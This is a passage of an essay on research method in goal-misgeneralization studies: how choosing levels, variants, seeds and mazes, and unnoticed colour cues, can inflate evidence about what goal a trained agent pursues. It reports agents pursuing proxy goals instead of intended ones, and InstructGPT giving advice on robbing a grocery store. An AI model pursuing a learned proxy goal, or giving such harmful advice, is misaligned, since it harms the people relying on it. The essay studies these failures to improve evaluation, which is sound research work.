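In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the coin in the agent's internal features. They reused Langosco and colleagues' test to study when an agent should ask an expert for help, and trained two programs on the test levels to decide, at every step, whether the agent or the expert should act. The program that received the screen image as input called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other program, which received only the agent's internal features, called the expert less often with the coin present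 (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It tended to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to lie.

Trinh and colleagues inferred that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. This is uncertain, because the program may have failed to use information that was there. If they are right, it would be misleading to say that the agent prefers moving right to getting the coin, since it can't tell that there is a coin. A rule for placing the coin can also create new cues. For example, an agent with no notion of a coin could have learned from these levels that ledges are worth visiting.

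The baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. Armstrong and colleagues presented a proprietary method called ACE. It uses the training levels and unrewarded play in the new levels to form two guesses about the intended reward. A person can then pick the right guess, or a more cautious version of the agent can pursue both.

| CoinRun agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the random program |
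|---|---|---|
| Random program that moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, pursuing both guesses | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after a person picks the guess | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues called the last result a more than four-fold improvement on the ordinary agent, which is correct when comparing the agents' leads over the random program. The improvement is 21% when comparing how often the agents got the coin. They also noted that their score for the ordinary agent was quite different from the original study's. One of the original researchers confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines and said the new scoring method was reasonable.

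### Which trained agent to show

Training the same program with a different random seed produces a different agent, so researchers also choose which agents to test and which to show. Koch and colleagues needed about 30 hours on a graphics processor to train one CoinRun agent, so it is practical to train several agents but not hundreds. Langosco and colleagues reported that the behavior was consistent across seeds. The agent borrowed from Hilton's team adds useful evidence, because the people who trained it had no stake in the result.

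Shah and colleagues disclosed how they chose which results to report. For CoinRun, they trained ten agents, kept the version of each that had earned the most reward during training, and averaged the results. For a game with monsters, they trained ten agents for each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the other eight. For a tree-chopping game, they showed one run picked at random and wrote that the others behaved similarly.

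Picking an agent at random or by its training score is fairly safe, because neither method depends on what the agent does in the test. Discarding the extremes makes an average steadier but hides how much agents differ. If one agent in ten had learned the intended goal, readers might never find out. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped performance by cheese position, they avoided this by using the first of their eight agents for each training setup.

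### When to stop building

A published level is usually the last of several attempts. The 2021 forum post says its authors created the CoinRun test environment "to induce" the failure, but it is harder to find out how many other environments a team tried. When Maximilian Kaufmann asked whether the results in the DeepMind examples had taken much "coaxing", Rohin Shah answered from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong.

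In the game with monsters, the agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. It trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, and the test measured whether it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The paper states that the monsters were made faster by giving them a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. Readers can reproduce the game from that, but they can't tell that the team sped the monsters up because earlier agents had run away instead of collecting shields.

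The tree game began as a version of the monster game for an agent that never stops learning. The team couldn't find a training algorithm that worked, and the agent typically didn't even learn to collect shields. After quite a while, the team removed the shields and built a simpler game in which an agent earns points for chopping trees, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent now learned, and after the team adjusted the training settings somewhat, it chopped down nearly all the trees before it learned to leave some standing. By contrast, the arithmetic test in which the language model Gopher asked needless questions worked immediately.

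Of the two examples that arose without researchers trying to produce them, only the agent that followed its partner to colored spheres is a clear case. The other is InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Its trainers had told raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the raters may well have preferred the harmful answer. Shah and colleagues therefore listed InstructGPT as a "possible example". Researchers who build an environment themselves at least avoid this uncertainty, because they know what they rewarded.

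### How far the existence-proof defense goes

The obvious defense of these adjustments is that Shah and colleagues at DeepMind needed only one real case. Spreading out the objects in a crowded grid so that an agent learns to plan its path is as reasonable as repairing a faulty instrument. They also limited their claim, writing that many of their examples "were deliberately designed to display goal misgeneralization" and so give little information about how likely it is in practice. Langosco and colleagues likewise set out to show only a plausible proxy goal.

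The defense is strongest when researchers adjust the game before training. Making the monsters faster produced a new agent rather than making an existing one look better, and the new agent really did collect more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. The discarded agents matter for estimating how often training goes wrong in this way, but they don't make the final agent's behavior any less real. Adjusting the test levels after training is different because every level then gives evidence about the same agent. If that agent collects shields in one level and ignores them in another, leaving out the second level changes what readers will believe about its goal.

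Collections of examples have a related weakness. Shah and colleagues included an example only if the system behaved badly in the new setting, visibly kept its abilities and had an "attributable goal", meaning some non-trivial task at which it was nearly optimal. The team dropped the news-summary test under this last requirement because the model's behavior was merely odd. The requirement is sensible for choosing clear illustrations, but it ensures that every system in the collection looks as if it is pursuing a goal. Because the team left out incoherent failures, the collection can't support the claim that systems that fail in new situations usually do so by pursuing a coherent goal.

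An existence proof also doesn't settle which goal a particular agent has. The agent in the monster game didn't collect shields at every opportunity. Shah and colleagues placed its goal somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters are present. A liking for shields would explain why it kept collecting them, but so would stocking up in case the monsters return. An agent can carry at most ten shields, so a level where it starts with ten and sees no monsters would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that is stocking up would have no reason to go near another shield, while one that likes shields might still go out of its way to reach it.

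## How picking among variants weakens the evidence

A researcher could build the level with ten shields, see something unexpected, and try other levels until one comes out as hoped. Readers who see only the last level will overrate it as evidence. How much they overrate it depends on how many levels the researcher tried and how easily each could have come out as hoped even if the explanation were wrong. The probabilities in the calculations below are illustrative, since the real ones differ from agent to agent and are mostly unknown.

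### One fit out of ten

Suppose a researcher believes that an agent's goal is "move right" and tests it in new variants, where its behavior either fits that explanation or doesn't. Suppose also that the behavior would fit in one variant out of five even if the explanation were wrong, perhaps because the layout leaves the agent little choice. The behavior then has a 0.2 probability of fitting by chance in any one variant. The chance comes from which variants the researcher happened to build, since the agent may do the same thing every time.

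If a researcher builds ten variants with independent results, and a wrong explanation has a 20% chance of fitting each one, the chance that it fits none of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The researcher therefore has about an 89% chance of getting at least one supporting example to publish.

The strength of such an example as evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the explanation is right than if it is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, called the Bayes factor. Suppose the behavior fits a given variant with probability 0.9 if the explanation is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. If the researcher chose one variant in advance, a fit has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises a 50% prior to 82%. If the researcher tried ten variants and reports only that at least one fitted, the Bayes factor is about 1/0.89, or 1.1, which raises the same prior to only 53%.

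| Variants tried | Probability that at least one fits if the explanation is wrong | Bayes factor of "at least one fitted" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

The first few extra attempts cause most of the drop in the Bayes factor. Allowing a second attempt lowers it from 4.5 to 2.8, though few people would think of that as searching.

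The agent did run past the coin in the published variant, and that result would keep its Bayes factor of 4.5 if the researcher had named the variant beforehand. But if the researcher instead publishes one of the fitting variants, picked at random, the probability that the third variant is the published one is a tenth of 0.89 if the explanation is wrong and a tenth of almost exactly 1 if it is right. The ratio is still 1.1, because even if the explanation were wrong, at least one variant would probably have fit and been published.

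Publishing several selected examples overstates the evidence even more than publishing one. If a researcher builds ten mazes and shows only the three that came out as predicted, readers who think these were the only mazes will multiply three factors of 4.5 and get a Bayes factor of 91. But at least three of ten mazes would fit with probability 0.32 even if the explanation were wrong, so the real figure is about 3. If readers then learned that the agent had not behaved as predicted in any of the other seven mazes, the complete result would count against the explanation by about 23,000 to one.

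Reporting all ten results therefore restores the information that selection removed. Each fit multiplies the odds by 4.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. Six fits and four failures give a Bayes factor of about 2, which barely favors the explanation. Seven fits give about 73, and five give about 0.06, which is fairly strong evidence against it. Changing one failure to a fit multiplies the Bayes factor by 36 because about nine variants should fit if the explanation is right, but only about two if it is wrong.

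The researcher can also adjust that confidence after seeing the results. Someone who sees five fits might say that the agent only tends to move right, so a fit had a probability of 0.6 all along. The five fits then give a Bayes factor of 7.6 in favor of this weaker explanation, instead of nearly 18 to one against the original. The weaker explanation may well be true, but the 7.6 exaggerates the support for it because the researcher chose it after counting the fits.

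Readers usually don't know how many variants a researcher tried. If they think one and ten are equally likely, and that a researcher with no fits would have published nothing, a single published fit gives them a Bayes factor of about 1.7. A researcher who fixed one variant in advance but can't prove it therefore loses most of the credit for doing so.

### Variants that resemble each other

Real variants are rarely independent. Someone who keeps repairing the same level produces near copies, and the agent will tend to do the same thing in all of them. Searching through them is therefore less likely to turn up a result that fits a wrong explanation. If ten variants consist of five pairs, and both members of each pair always give the same result, a wrong explanation has five chances to fit instead of ten. The probability that it fits at least once falls from 0.89 to 0.67, and the Bayes factor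 of a selected example rises from 1.1 to 1.5. If all ten are perfect copies, selection has no effect, and a fit has the same Bayes factor of 4.5 as if the researcher had built just one variant.

Similarity between variants also weakens the evidence, even when every result is reported. Eight fits among ten independent variants have a Bayes factor of about 2,600. If the ten variants are five identical pairs, and four of the pairs fit, the Bayes factor is 51. Ten fits among ten perfect copies have a Bayes factor of only 4.5, but a reader who treated the copies as independent tests would calculate more than three million.

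Variants can also be alike in a less obvious way, when a rival goal calls for the same behavior in all of them, as "reach the wall" and "move right" do in CoinRun levels that look very different. Suppose that, if "move right" is wrong, there is a one in ten chance that the real goal is a rival that calls for the same behavior in every variant on the researcher's list. Then no number of results that fit "move right" can raise its odds by more than a factor of ten, even if the variants look very different and the researcher reports every result honestly.

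### Many levels of one variant

Levels of the same variant resemble each other even more closely, and they are very easy to produce. Suppose the claim is about how often an agent runs past the coin when somebody has moved it. Suppose also that this rate averages 0.5 over all the variants people might build, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between variants. The agent might run past the coin in a quarter of the levels in one variant and three quarters in another.

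A researcher picks V variants at random, runs the agent on L levels of each, and averages the results. The variance of that average is

B²/V + W²/(V × L).

B is the standard deviation between variants, here 0.25. W² is the average variance between levels of the same variant, which for a yes-or-no outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, roughly how far the measured average typically lies from the true one. Adding levels to the same variants shrinks only the second term, and reducing the first requires more variants.

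| Test | Total levels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 variant, 1,000 levels | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 1 variant, 10,000 levels | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| 5 variants, 200 levels each | 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 20 variants, 50 levels each | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 20 variants, 5 levels each | 100 | 0.07 |

A researcher learns far more about the wider rate from 100 levels spread over 20 variants than from 10,000 levels of a single variant. If they treated 1,000 levels of one variant as independent tests of the wider claim, they would calculate a standard error of about 0.016, which is sixteen times too small.

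All this assumes that the researcher picked the variants at random. If the researcher builds ten and publishes the one where the agent ran past the coin most often, the published rate will be well above 0.5. For rates that form a smooth hump between 0 and 1 with this average and spread, the highest of ten is about 0.87 on average. Testing the agent on another thousand levels of that variant would seem to confirm the finding, because 0.87 is that variant's true rate. Only new variants would show that the usual rate is 0.5. Choosing the variant after testing only a few levels of each would exaggerate the rate further, because selecting results for statistical significance leads researchers to overestimate effects, as Gelman notes in *The Failure of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing When Studying Incremental Changes*.

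Counting levels instead of variants is a mistake psychologists know from experiments on language. If a researcher compares how quickly people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, some sets of words will favor the nouns and others the verbs, because words differ. Testing more people makes the result for those 40 words more precise but doesn't add any words. Clark named this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. An analysis treats the words as fixed if it assumes that anyone repeating the study would use the same ones, and as random if it treats them as a sample from a larger population. Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2017) restate Clark's point that when the words are treated as fixed, the results extend to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same words.

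The error can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect and found that two common tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Nearly four decades after Clark's paper, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that analyses still seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli, despite numerous warnings.

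In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2022) extended the argument to everything that researchers hold constant but mean to generalize over, including the task, the instructions and the experimenter. His main example is a replication with more than 2,000 participants at 31 sites. After watching a video of a crime, people who described the culprit were worse at picking out the face than people who listed countries and capitals. The researchers called the effect robust, but every site had used the same video, with one culprit and one lineup.

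Yarkoni fitted the data again, adding an assumed variance for the choice of video. With a variance of 0.05, less than the 0.075 he estimated between sites, the 95% interval already included effects in the opposite direction. With a variance of 0.5, meant to cover the instructions and other features that stayed the same as well, the interval reached down to −0.8, and he called the estimate "essentially worthless".

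He had to assume those variances because a study with a single video can't show how much videos differ. Someone who believes they hardly differ can assume a value near zero and keep the original conclusion. Similarly, a thousand levels of a single game variant can't be used to estimate B, so the width of an interval that accounts for B depends on a guess. The alternative is to make a narrower claim. A thousand levels are excellent evidence that this agent runs past the coin in levels made by this generator, with the coin placed by this rule.

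### When several teams design the test

*Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020) examined how much results differ between study designs in psychology. Fifteen research teams wrote materials to test five hypotheses, each with an unpublished study in its favor. Apart from the people who had contributed the hypotheses, the designers didn't know what the original studies had done or found. They received each hypothesis as a neutral question, such as whether negotiators who open with an extreme offer are trusted more, less or the same.

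The project had 64 sets of materials, including the originals. More than 15,000 people in two separate samples took the tests. They were randomly assigned to different teams' versions, so similar groups of people answered each version. The table shows effects in the first sample, measured in standard deviations except in the last row, which gives correlations.

| Hypothesis | Average effect | Standard deviation between designs | Share of the variation due to chance |
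|---|---|---|---|
| People say they have automatic prejudices | 0.07 | 0.53 | 1% |
| Extreme first offers reduce trust | 1.04 | 0.78 | 2% |
| People morally praise those who work without needing to | 0.33 | 0.30 | 6% |
| A sports league's ban on a drug matters more than a legal ban | 0.07 | 0.20 | 12% |
| People who judge by moral rules rather than outcomes are happier | 0.06 | 0.10 | 24% |

For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' designs produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. A researcher free to pick one design could have published either result, backed by several hundred participants and a sound analysis. More participants would hardly have helped. For the hypothesis about prejudice, for example, the spread between designs was about ten times the error from sampling people.

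The original questions about prejudice asked whether people agreed with statements such as "I sometimes have prejudiced feelings". Most people did, in the original study and in both new samples. But other teams' questions often produced a different result, and the average effect across both samples was zero. Landy and colleagues suspected that qualifiers such as "sometimes" had made it easy to agree.

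When the second sample took the same 64 tests, the effects correlated at 0.92 with those from the first, although they were somewhat smaller overall. When Landy and colleagues combined the two samples, all five original designs produced their effects again. But only two of the five hypotheses, those about extreme offers and needless work, held up across the other teams' designs. Someone who had repeated only the original studies would have believed all five. Similarly, the variant that scores 0.87 can keep scoring 0.87 each time it is repeated, without showing that the result holds in other variants.

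Bad designs don't seem to explain the differences. Other scientists rated how informative each set of materials was, and leaving out the 18 lowest-rated sets changed little. The teams also didn't differ in their ability to get large effects. Landy and colleagues thought their project probably understated the usual spread in results, because they recruited the teams through their own networks and allowed only simple online tests of five minutes or less.

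### Designers who know the hypothesis

The teams in that project mostly had no stake in the outcome and didn't know which outcome anyone wanted. But researchers who test an agent's goal normally have an explanation in mind when they start building the test environments. In *Experimenter Philosophy*, Strickland and Suben (2012) tested how such expectations affect results. They had Yale undergraduates design experiments on whether people attribute mental states to groups, and gave each student one of two opposing hypotheses at random. Each student wrote sentences about the mental states of groups, and people online rated how natural the sentences sounded. The ratings tended to support the hypothesis the student had received.

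The people who rated the sentences never met the students, so a student's expectations could affect the ratings only through the wording. The students also had no results to select from when they wrote the sentences, so this problem differs from trying ten variants and publishing one. Fixing a variant in advance would not have prevented it.

Experienced researchers can probably do the same thing without noticing. Before the results of the 64 tests were out, Landy and colleagues asked 141 scientists to predict them from the materials and sample sizes. The average predictions correlated at 0.71 with the actual effects. Much of that accuracy came from knowing which hypotheses were plausible, but the scientists could also tell, to a lesser extent, which designs would favor a given hypothesis more. A designer with that ability can lean towards favorable materials before collecting any data. Landy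 and colleagues give a likely example from the study of moral judgment, where researchers who think such judgments are intuitive tend to use simple, emotional scenarios, while those who think they come from reasoning tend to use complicated dilemmas.

In the example with the agent, this kind of choice raises the 0.2. Suppose the researcher has watched the agent for weeks and knows that it drifts right in open levels, whatever the reason. The agent's behavior in an open level might then fit "move right" with probability 0.6 even if that isn't its goal. This lowers the Bayes factor of a fit from 4.5 to 1.5, even though the researcher built only one variant, fixed it in advance and reported it in full.

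The same knowledge can make a test stronger. A researcher who builds a level where the known rival goals would all send the agent left might bring the probability of a chance fit down to 0.05, and a fit would then have a Bayes factor of 18. A random sample of variants suits claims about how often an agent does something. For deciding between particular goals, a few variants in which those goals predict different behavior can be more informative than many random ones, as Amin and Singh found with their mazes. This requires the researcher to choose the variants by what the goals predict and to report every result.

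### From human subjects to trained agents

The figures from psychology don't carry over directly to tests of agents. Landy and colleagues' teams wrote different questionnaires with different ways of measuring the answer, whereas variants of CoinRun share their rules, graphics and usually scoring, so the spread between their results could easily be smaller. The undergraduates who wrote sentences for Strickland and Suben had less experience than most people who build test environments, but they also had no chance to test their materials and adjust them, as researchers working with agents routinely do.

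The limited evidence from AI systems is mixed. Brown and Young's agents were fairly consistent across pairs of objects, but the position of the cheese strongly affected some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents, and Vaccaro's anchoring results went in both directions. B probably depends a great deal on the agent and the kind of change, so its value in one game is a poor guide to its value in another.

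Testing one network on a thousand levels gives a thousand observations of one subject, unlike testing a thousand people, who each have a different history. If the claim is about agents trained in a certain way, rather than about that one network, the variance must include another term for differences between training runs. Suppose that agents trained with different random seeds differ in their average rate with a standard deviation of 0.1. Testing just one of them on 20 variants of 50 levels each then gives a standard error of about 0.12, compared with 0.06 without the extra term, and adding variants can't bring it below 0.1.

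Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can reset the same network to the same state before every level, so it doesn't get tired or learn from one variant what to do in the next. The researcher can therefore measure B directly for a given agent, whereas a psychologist would have to spread the variants over different people. But the formula also assumes that the variants are a random sample from some larger population, and nobody has a list of all the ways to alter a maze from which to draw one. When one team thinks up all twenty variants, the standard error of 0.06 doesn't account for the variants the team didn't think of.

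## Unintended cues in a test variant: the color and shape experiments

Researchers can also build a test variant without noticing every way it differs from training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently following color rather than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) reexamined the same code and found unintended differences between the two objects. They then trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out what the agents were responding to.

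### Lines that vanished from the screen

The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a copy shrunk to 64 by 64. The mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25, and in the largest ones each square is only two or three pixels wide in the shrunken copy. In a sample of 100 levels, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the shrinking made the line invisible in about half of them and the gem in only about a fifth. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

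An agent that can't see the red line isn't choosing against it, so the original result is weaker evidence than it looked. But the vanishing lines can't explain all of that result. If an agent had no preference, headed for whichever object it could see, and was equally likely to reach either when it saw both or neither, it would take the gem in about 65% of levels, well short of 89%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also suggest that the agent might have learned a separate way of finding invisible goals, such as following the left-hand wall, in which case some of its behavior in the test would have nothing to do with color or shape.

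### A smaller maze and a hundred agents

For the new test, they drew lines and gems in eight pure colors, with red, green and blue each absent or at full strength. Every maze was 5 by 5, which kept both shapes visible after the shrinking. The mazes had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Langosco and colleagues had handled that problem by excluding some levels from their count.

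The smaller maze also cut the time to train one agent on a graphics processor from about 40 hours to about 40 minutes. At that rate, training 100 agents on one processor takes less than three days instead of more than five months. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels.

The color and shape experiments measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. The baseline for accidental contact was an invisible object, like the invisible coin in CoinRun. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of levels. Reaching one object first in about 80% of levels therefore indicates a full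 preference for it.

The forum version of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the first agent trained reached the yellow gem before the red line 81% of the time and took 4 steps on average. The original finding still held after the flaws were removed. Most of the 100 agents also strongly preferred the gem, although several competent ones had no preference.

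### A green line instead of a red one

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then gave the same 100 agents a choice between the yellow gem and a green line. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Agent-3016 went for the line and Agent-3472 for the gem. Both were fully competent, and their training differed only in the random seed, which is the number in each agent's name. With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem again, though some became less competent.

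If these agents had been following the color yellow, they would have taken the gem whatever the color of the line. A researcher who chose a green line for the original test and trained only Agent-3016 would have concluded that agents generalize by shape. Red was a natural choice, and there is no sign that anyone tried other colors and discarded them. The earlier version of the original test, with a yellow star and a red gem, wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because its wrong-colored object was also red.

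The green-line results also qualify Langosco and colleagues' remark that the behavior was consistent across random seeds. Most of the 100 agents behaved alike when the line was red, but many of them behaved differently from one another when it was green. The variation between training runs therefore depends on the test variant, so a team can't measure it on one variant and assume it holds for the next.

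### What the agents could see

A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is red and green together, without blue. Against a black background, the yellow training line shows up in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find it using either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed that each agent had come to rely on one channel more or less arbitrarily. The table shows which objects an agent could see on a black background if it used only one channel.

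| Choice in the test | Agent that uses only the red channel | Agent that uses only the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both | Gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Gem | Both |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line or green line | Red line | Green line |

This would explain why agents disagreed about the green line and agreed about the blue one. It also implies that shape matters more than the paper's emphasis on color suggests. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright to an agent that uses only the green channel, so if the agent consistently chooses the line, it must be responding to the shape.

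Red and green are equivalent in the table, but far more agents chose the green line over the gem than chose the red line over it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the difference came from the game's nine background textures, which contain uneven amounts of the three colors and so make objects easier to see in some channels than in others. They trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines were much more similar. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

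If the channel explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red line probably relies on the green channel, so it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a regression across the 100 agents and found an R² of 0.56, meaning that the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the second. This is better evidence for the explanation than its fit to the results that suggested it, because the prediction could have failed. But both choices include a red line, so agents that avoided red lines for some other reason would also have produced a correlation.

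### What the channels leave unexplained

The relationship was weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected, and they wrote that something else seemed to be happening. Agent-8894, for example, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. If it relied on the green channel, it should barely have detected the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to prefer the line shape and, less strongly, the color green.

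Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization, because a red line shows up in only one channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so an agent that ignored shape should have had no preference, and one that followed shape should have taken the line. The agents that pursued the gem must have been responding to something else, perhaps the green in the yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek said they could not explain the result.

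Some agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time. They stepped on the other line less often than they would have by accident, so they may have been avoiding it. The authors suggest that these agents perceived the blue and green lines as walls. In that case, the preference score combines attraction to the red line with avoidance of the other line, so calling it a preference for red would be only partly right.

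In a maze with no visible objects, some agents trained on the yellow line needed 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement, so they had evidently learned some way of searching.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the agents with black backgrounds in 14 setups, which gave them many results to choose from. The main text concentrates on the most interesting setups, but they plotted all 14 in an appendix, along with the tests that didn't fit their explanation, so readers can see what the main text left out.

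### Rare agents

To see how unusual an agent could be, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White contains red, green and blue, so the agents could learn the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results for outliers.

Of the 512 agents, only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Two others didn't prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored blue. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but it strongly preferred purple lines. Agent-2505 was competent in every test and had no color preference.

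Anyone who searches this many results will find some extreme ones, but chance differences between levels can't explain a strong preference over 1,000 levels. The standard error over that many levels is at most 1.6 percentage points. The authors applied the same reasoning to Agent-6406, which seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan. All three preferences were between 45% and 50%, so they dismissed the cycle as almost certainly a statistical artifact.

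The frequency of such agents is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, a team that trains ten agents has a 98% chance of seeing none. A team that trained only Agent-439 could describe its preference correctly, but the description would very probably be wrong for the next agent trained in the same way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore warn that an explanation of a model's behavior may no longer hold after the model is retrained with another seed.

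Larger systems also vary between training runs. The forum version cites a project that trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds and tested them for gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation that measured this bias ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7.

A more recent example, *Why2Speak* (2026), compares three runs of training for accuracy with three of training for faithful reasoning, scoring how strongly behavior depended on the reasoning. The accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Each score was statistically significant on its own, even though one accuracy run had the opposite sign from the other two. The scores varied more between runs than between the two kinds of training. With only three runs of each, the true difference between the methods is very uncertain.

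### Beyond the simplified maze

The maze made it practical to train so many agents, but it may also have limited what they learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that it might not be varied enough for agents to generalize meaningfully, and they expect more complex agents to show real preferences between color and shape even if these agents didn't. They also note that real-world objects rarely have colors confined to one or two channels. A reviewer wrote that the study could be a "microscopic examination of something irrelevant", a point accepted in the forum version. The particular explanation may apply only to such mazes, but the study still shows that a test meant to compare two features can depend on a third that the researchers hadn't considered.

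Brown and Young's study, the closest recent follow-up, used a different network and somewhat larger mazes. Its red, green and blue objects each used a single color channel, so no color contained another in the way that yellow contains red. Shape usually outweighed color, but this depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black objects followed shape, perhaps because the walls were also black.

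Earlier training also affected preferences. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, though they argue that the many similar training sequences partly make up for this. Their argument supports the averages across agents more than the contrast between the cross and the diamond, where another seed might have changed either agent's preference.

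Psychologists once had a similar dispute about rats. Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning* that Edward Tolman's laboratory reported in 1946 that rats learned to go to a fixed place much faster than to make a fixed turn. Two years later, Blodgett and McCutchan trained rats in plain surroundings with a single reflective disc as a landmark. Rats could reach the food either by going to the same place or by making the same turn. When the disc was moved to the other side of the room, most rats kept making the same turn. After a decade of conflicting experiments, Frank Restle concluded in 1957 that a rat "will use all relevant cues" and is by nature neither a place learner nor a turn learner. Surroundings with many visible landmarks favored learning a place, and plain ones favored learning a turn. Williams (1974), summarizing Restle's review in *An Application of Geometric Principles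 to the Place-Versus-Response Issue*, reports that the most important cue for learning a place was the position of the rats' own cages in the room.

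## Which mazes are counted: one network with two apparent goals

A trained network can seem to pursue different goals in different mazes, so the goal that researchers report depends on which mazes they count. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes containing a piece of cheese. They concluded that the network pursues several goals and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues.

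### One network out of fifteen

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks on this game. They always put the cheese in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2×2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15×15. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and the network sees the whole maze at every step. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares.

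When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the first network ignored it and went to the corner. Networks trained with larger regions found the cheese more often. Mini and colleagues worked mainly with the 5×5 network, which they chose because it sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese and because its behavior is easy to follow. They don't seem to have searched for a network that suited their conclusion. An earlier forum post by Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023), also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, calls the 5×5 network "the first and only net we looked at".

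Choosing the 5×5 network still made it likely that the study would find two goals. With the 1×1 network, the mouse goes to the corner, and with the 15×15 network, it nearly always finds the cheese. When the 5×5 network was trained, heading for the corner brought the mouse close to the cheese, but it then had to find the right square. Training therefore rewarded both heading for the corner and heading for nearby cheese.

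### Mazes where the mouse has to choose

In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the route is the same for both goals. Mini and colleagues wanted mazes where the two routes split at some square, which they called the decision square. They sampled 10,000 mazes, ran the network once in each, and dropped every maze without a decision square. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, to test the network outside its training conditions. This left 5,239 mazes.

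The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes left after filtering, a high rate for a network that the paper introduces as one that "often navigates towards the top-right corner". The filters probably lowered this rate. A mouse heading for the corner would generally reach the cheese in the 4,761 dropped mazes, and if this mouse did so in all of them, its success rate over the full sample would be about 85%.

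Both filters are reasonable, since the dropped mazes can't distinguish between the two goals. But the second filter also changed the mix of maze sizes. A 5×5 maze lies entirely within the corner region, so the filter removed every maze of that size or smaller. The 71.4% therefore depends on how many mazes of each larger size the generator produces.

A follow-up on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023), put the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found it in 40% of 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares. The author used this size because success in 25×25 mazes was "extremely low". The table shows what a reader might conclude from each set of mazes alone.

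| Mazes | How often the mouse reached the cheese | Apparent goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, as in training | Nearly always | Cheese |
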